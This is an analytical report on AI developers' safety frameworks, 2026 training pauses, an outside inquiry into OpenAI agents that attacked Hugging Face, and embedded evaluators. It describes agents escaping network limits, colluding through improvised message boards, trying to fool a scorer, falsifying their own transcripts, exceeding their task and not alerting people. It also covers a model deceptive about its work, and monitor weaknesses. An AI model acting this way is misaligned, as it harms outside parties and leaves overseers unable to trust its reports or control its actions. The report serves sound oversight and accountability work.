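Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 combines better protection of the model's weights against theft with measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards once it could substantially increase someone's ability to obtain, produce or use such weapons. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, it had to hold the model back.

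### The Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind later published its own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

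The three leading developers already had frameworks, so the summit mattered most for the rest. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) counted another 13 companies that intended to publish one by the deadline. Some were late. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's February 2025 draft was mostly placeholders and that a fuller version came six months after the deadline.

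Alaga and colleagues proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, which they broke down into 21 indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gives quotations and reasons for every score. This approach can expose vague promises, because the grader has to find the words that meet each criterion. But a company can score well on its written framework and then ignore it.

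### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that in internal tests the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company applied the safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for them, and it described the step as "precautionary and provisional". It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers that screen prompts and answers for weapons-related content, rewards for people who report ways around them, and tighter security for the model's weights.

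Only Anthropic judged whether the model needed these measures. There is outside evidence that the safeguards were real, since British and American government testers attacked them and found weaknesses, which Anthropic then addressed.

Anthropic's public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for ASL-3 safeguards, among them real-time classifiers and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Anthropic was preparing these safeguards seven months before it needed them, which is fairly good evidence that the threshold influenced its work. It might have built similar filters without a framework, but perhaps later. Anthropic announced the safeguards and released the model on the same day, so nothing suggests that the framework delayed the launch.

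Anthropic had also just made the standard slightly easier to meet. ASL-3 security had never required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. On 14 May Anthropic widened that exception to cover all insiders who were either sophisticated or working under a state's influence. It called the revision minor, but sophisticated insiders are among the people best placed to steal a model.

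### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. Partners in its defensive programme, Project Glasswing, still got access. Anthropic also moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy, and prioritised that work over research where necessary. Both decisions probably cost it revenue.

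The framework doesn't seem to have required the limited release, since the thresholds in Anthropic's version history concern weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research, not hacking. That same month Anthropic clarified in the policy that it could pause development even when the policy didn't require it. AISI's tests of the model give some independent support for Anthropic's stated concern.

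The decision not to sell the model was costly, but it is hard to credit to a framework. It also depended on the judgment of the people in charge at the time, and later management could have sold the model without breaking a rule.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one assessment the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it.

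OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built the stronger safeguards the framework required. It initially restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. The general release began two days after the designation.

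A "Critical" label can also serve as advertising, since customers can take it to mean that the model is exceptionally capable. But AISI's tests on a hardened network make the label credible, and OpenAI gave up some sales by restricting the capabilities it was advertising.

OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient rests on weaker evidence. It reported that Astra was far more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test of out-of-scope attacks. Both results can be correct because the scenarios differed. However, OpenAI had focused on this kind of restraint in training, and a model may learn to avoid one well-known failure without becoming cautious in general.

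### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become better at completing complex tasks (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*), so OpenAI gave up a product that customers might have wanted.

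Jain's "bar" concerned the model's behaviour, and no published account links the decision to a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Shelving the model is consistent, however, with OpenAI's statement in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

All the evidence comes from OpenAI, mostly through Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. The company had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure the day before its developer conference. It may also have had commercial reasons to cancel the release, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. The cancellation did OpenAI limited harm, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Even so, this is the clearest case of a company cancelling a planned release after its own safety tests.

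### Where the rules gave way

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know the next dangers in advance. When it released Opus 4, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also said it could not change the policy at any time, because changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. That procedure may prevent careless changes, but it takes place entirely within Anthropic's own governance.

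An earlier change was more defensible. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. Few companies volunteer such lapses. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline that it had itself missed.

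Other developers have interpreted their rules generously. Gallagher's organisation, The Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. She describes three cases:

- **OpenAI** rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026 but did not apply all the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that critics thought its framework required. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for that ability.
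- **Google** had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". That February it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and at first told Gallagher that the older model's evaluations applied. It later said it had run additional tests.
- **xAI** barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding.

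The xAI case is the most damaging because the model was well above a numerical threshold. The other two cases involve disputed wording, and Gallagher writes as a campaigner for stricter rules. But no outsider had the authority to settle either dispute before the model was released.

### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge to pause development if the required safeguards weren't ready. Instead, Anthropic would publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" with safety goals and "Risk Reports" that estimate the danger from its models. The policy also set out a procedure for external review of those reports.

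Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that crossing certain thresholds would have forced a very expensive slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company "to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Two weeks before the new version of the policy, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. The company admitted that such determinations were becoming harder to make with confidence and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

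GovAI was cautiously sympathetic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. Gallagher was unsympathetic. She quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, and concludes that Anthropic's requirements failed because they applied only to Anthropic. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who criticised three other developers for the same retreat, said such changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

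Karnofsky's account of the pressure is convincing, but it supports the critics at least as much as it supports Anthropic. If a company can't be trusted to judge a threshold fairly when the answer could hurt its business, it could let someone else judge and keep the consequence of crossing the threshold. Version 3.0 removed the consequence instead. Version 3.2, in April, went some way towards outside judgment by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

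How a company defines its thresholds can matter as much as what it pledges. Also in April, Anthropic clarified that its AI research threshold refers to a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Judging by employees' later estimates of their own productivity, Anthropic would have been far over a productivity threshold, but it was debatable whether it had crossed the one it chose. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance.

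Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, was the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth in 2026. A rule that lasts a few weeks can hardly restrain a training project that takes months, although frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast.

### The training pauses of 2026

The pledge to pause had been gone for five months when Anthropic did pause some of its work. OpenAI paused much more.

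| Company | Dates | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training had resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | From 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Many workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
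| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still on hold |
| Anthropic | After the same incidents | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | In-house tests soon resumed; Anthropic gave no date for external ones |

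OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes for the summer pauses: the Hugging Face attack and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. The attack seems to have mattered more. OpenAI immediately stopped models from running code in its research clusters, and later said the two-week pause was to secure its training systems after the attack. The framework's clearest effects were the hold on Astra work from 7 August and the requirement to monitor all of the model's tool use.

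OpenAI also said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Before July, it had not monitored all training and evaluation runs in which models used tools. Anthropic had a similar gap, and admitted in its later assessment of the incidents that its pre-release auditing had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

The September pause followed another incident. On 20 September, a research model in training got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, OpenAI missed that deadline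 by about two hours.

Public pressure is harder to rule out. Employees of AI companies had published "Pacing the Frontier" in late July, and both companies had embarrassing break-ins to explain. But OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended, and Anthropic didn't disclose its own until 31 August. A company that paused mainly to protect its reputation would probably have announced the pause immediately. Pressure may still have influenced how long the pauses lasted and how much the companies disclosed.

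OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Outside experts estimated for Fortune (2026) that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack, which is small for a company of its size. The lost training time may have cost more, but nobody outside OpenAI has measured it.

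Before training resumed in October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape the rebuilt systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI therefore used the pause to reduce a specific danger. Outside confirmation is limited, however. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a separate review and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

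Safety frameworks fail on the fourth question because each company can rewrite its own. They mostly fail on the second because no outsider decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, though some thresholds are specific enough for critics to catch a breach. On the sixth question, the early work on ASL-3 and the restrictions on Astra are good evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does, but the most extensive pauses came after accidents.

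## The outside inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

After the July attack that led OpenAI to pause training, the company let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study what its agents had done. Their work resembled an accident investigation more than an audit. They saw an unusual amount of internal material, but OpenAI decided which period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

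OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet, but many found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of this to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role.

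### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
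| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents are using internal software as a message board; the staff on call let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of that software |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
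| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert shows OpenAI suspicious activity on its own infrastructure |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI did respond to the compromise it found on 5 July, taking the software offline and closing the weaknesses that it knew about. But it says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages were, and it admits that some early signals could have led it to respond earlier.

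Hugging Face also helped identify the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. Without that evidence, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to establish what its agents had done.

### The terms of the inquiry

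In late July, METR called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of AI misbehaviour, as The Decoder reported. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The agreement listed seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed.

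The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. The researchers could not ask how the behaviour had developed in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The researchers took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The researchers state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful because it would have been awkward for OpenAI to suppress a major finding without the researchers saying so.

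Wijk and colleagues also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but this concern limited their independence, and readers cannot tell which passages it softened.

A redaction left it partly unclear whether OpenAI had ever meant to release the main model. When OpenAI first disclosed its role, it described the second model as a more capable pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August it was calling the main model a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The researchers could only relay this statement, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model. The researchers also had no mandate to ask whether the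 model had contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data.

### Six days instead of two

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts of agents' runs and later received about 200 more. The full record of the message board arrived late on the final day. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

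On the second visit, the researchers measured how much activity their transcripts were missing. They chose 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then used a simple search to collect about 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, and invited the researchers to a third visit on 15 and 16 August.

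This time they identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 in 100 begins at about 94.6%, but it rules out another gap as large as the first.

The outside investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if the inquiry had ended on schedule. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice, but it could have refused either time.

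Many transcripts in the larger collection ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. Some errors went unnoticed for some time, and the analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent it described. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

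Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, but could not rule it out. People could not have read so many of OpenAI's confidential records in six days. A model from another company might have been less likely to excuse the agents, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read those records.

### What the inquiry found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts these figures with an earlier impression that only one or two agents were involved. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

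In the inquiry, Wijk and colleagues also concluded that most of the agents were primarily trying to learn how the test would be scored. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They were looking for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

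The evidence for this motive is the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of them and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, so their conclusion is probably right but isn't settled.

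OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Both accounts describe cheating, but the remedies differ. Keeping answers off the internet would stop agents from stealing them but would do little about agents that try to deceive whatever checks their work.

The two reports also differ on whether the agents managed to tamper with records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they saw were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true if those systems read different logs, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases that Wijk and colleagues found. This matters because OpenAI has since come to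 rely more on monitoring its agents.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. At least one refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried to.

### Questions the outsiders could not answer

Both reports treat the unsolvable tasks as an important cause. OpenAI supplied the best evidence for this. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

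Only OpenAI could examine the earlier training. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. It also found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more serious. This account is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but the outside investigators had no mandate to check it. They also did not check OpenAI's preliminary finding that a safeguard in its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

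The outside researchers could not question or rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the inquiry from testing whether the same model would still attack outsiders if given only solvable tasks. The outside researchers also never learned why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The attack weakened considerably then, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

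### What changed as a result

The incident, rather than the inquiry, prompted most of OpenAI's response. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July, four days before it agreed to the inquiry. Its two-week training pause also ended before the researchers published.

OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, but that statement is too general to credit the inquiry with any particular fix. The inquiry did lead OpenAI to assemble the fuller set of transcripts, after the outsiders showed that the first set was incomplete. It also gave the public a better account of the agents' reasoning and cooperation. It may have made OpenAI more willing to let METR and Redwood in for their later security review, though the embarrassment of the attack would have had the same effect.

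### Comparison with an air accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator, investigates air accidents in the United States. Airlines must report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB can inspect equipment, question witnesses and subpoena documents, and it chooses which questions to investigate. An AI investigator with similar powers could have examined the warnings in May and the decision in June to let the evaluation continue. It could also have required OpenAI to rerun the main model under strict containment.

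The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates. Airlines and manufacturers lend it technical staff to help establish the facts, much as nine OpenAI researchers answered questions for METR and Redwood. But the companies don't take part in the NTSB's analysis or decide the probable cause. The NTSB also doesn't need a company's invitation to investigate the next accident, so it has less reason to soften its criticism of a company.

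Publication also differs, because a company can send the NTSB its own proposed findings but cannot edit the final report. The law protects some material from disclosure, including cockpit voice recordings and, with exceptions, trade secrets. It also prevents people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's reports as evidence. A similar rule for AI could make companies more candid and would ease the researchers' fear that a harsh report might end cooperation.

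A statutory investigation also has weaknesses. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about a month, so speed isn't a decisive objection, but it often takes a year or more to finish an investigation. By then an AI company would have replaced the model several times. Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after reaching their agreement. The NTSB also cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. An AI accident board would still need trustworthy tools for reading the transcripts, because legal powers would not reduce their length.

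On the second of the six questions, the inquiry was an outside check on the agents' behaviour but not on OpenAI's conduct. It fails the third and fourth because no finding carried a consequence and OpenAI controlled the inquiry's access. On the sixth, it clearly improved public knowledge of the attack, but there is little evidence that it changed any safety decision.

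## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could read only the records that OpenAI gave them, so their conclusions rested partly on trust in the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had proposed a scale for stating how much of an audit's result depends on such trust. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** matches the best outside reviews of AI companies at the time. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
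- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to rely on the company's statements. The auditor can also draw conclusions about risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in both respects. The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** lets the auditor rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything important.

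Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two highest levels. A clean AAL-1 report means roughly that, if the company told the auditor the truth, the system behaves as claimed.

Developers change their models constantly, so an audit's findings can become misleading within weeks. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems, is more likely to notice such changes. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which have since signed agreements to evaluate OpenAI, so these co-authors have an interest in demand for this work.

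### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

- **Narrow investigations.** The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Broader information.** The evaluator can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.
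- **Employee-like access.** The evaluator has similar publication rights and sees much more.

Only METR has employee-like access. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

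Excluding architecture could matter for safety. Evaluators learn a lot from the reasoning models write out in words, and a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. METR could probably detect the effect, but it might have to rely on Anthropic to explain the cause.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it agrees with them, without revealing the redacted material. This discourages Anthropic from claiming confidentiality to hide an embarrassing finding, but readers still can't see the redacted evidence.

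SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic lists four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its arrangement with SecureBio does not meet the last one. A right to redact would be enough to keep dangerous biological details from being published. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

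### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
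- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI uses in post-training, the later stages of training.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He seems to be right, since Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's staff improve their models, although it will also publish findings.

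Apollo's assignment is closer to an independent check because it starts from four claims that evidence could refute: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One clear case from OpenAI's internal records would disprove the third claim. Six people will work on the assessment for four months and publish two reports.

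Apollo faces tighter rules on talking to staff at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a list of approved employees. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo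 can publish facts that logs seldom record, such as pressure on safety staff to approve a launch.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models (some unreleased), training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
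| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would, outside the excluded subjects | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it agrees with them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

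OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more on 12 September, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Messages from May and June 2026, for example, might have shown who understood the early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

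OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but says the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. On the published terms he is right, because an employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so it could still meet the pledge later.

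### What the evaluators have published

The best evidence of what embedded evaluators can find comes from a pilot inside OpenAI, held before either company announced its terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the building, and found several weaknesses OpenAI had not known about.

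OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards and that it had patched every weakness affecting those in use. This is fairly good evidence that the visit led to changes, although the researchers had not checked the patches. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, so its staff might eventually have found some of the weaknesses themselves.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary, so the public learned much less than the company did. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose the redactions. Apollo's new terms are better on this point.

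On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced its tiers, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. The review therefore provides little evidence of how the new terms work in practice.

METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research did not come from the embedded arrangement either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study was separate and had begun well before the arrangement, according to ETV Bharat. But the study shows how much a company can remove from a report without vetoing it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had seen no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of this question changed several times and that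 it had no confidence in the conclusion. Readers can't see what changed METR's mind, so they can't judge how fragile the conclusion is.

### The negotiations over publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But in an October Reuters story in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the private negotiations said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have softened.

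Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only its usual redaction of confidential information, not approval of full reports. Anthropic's terms a week later matched its description, so either the sources had overstated the dispute or Anthropic had changed its position during the talks.

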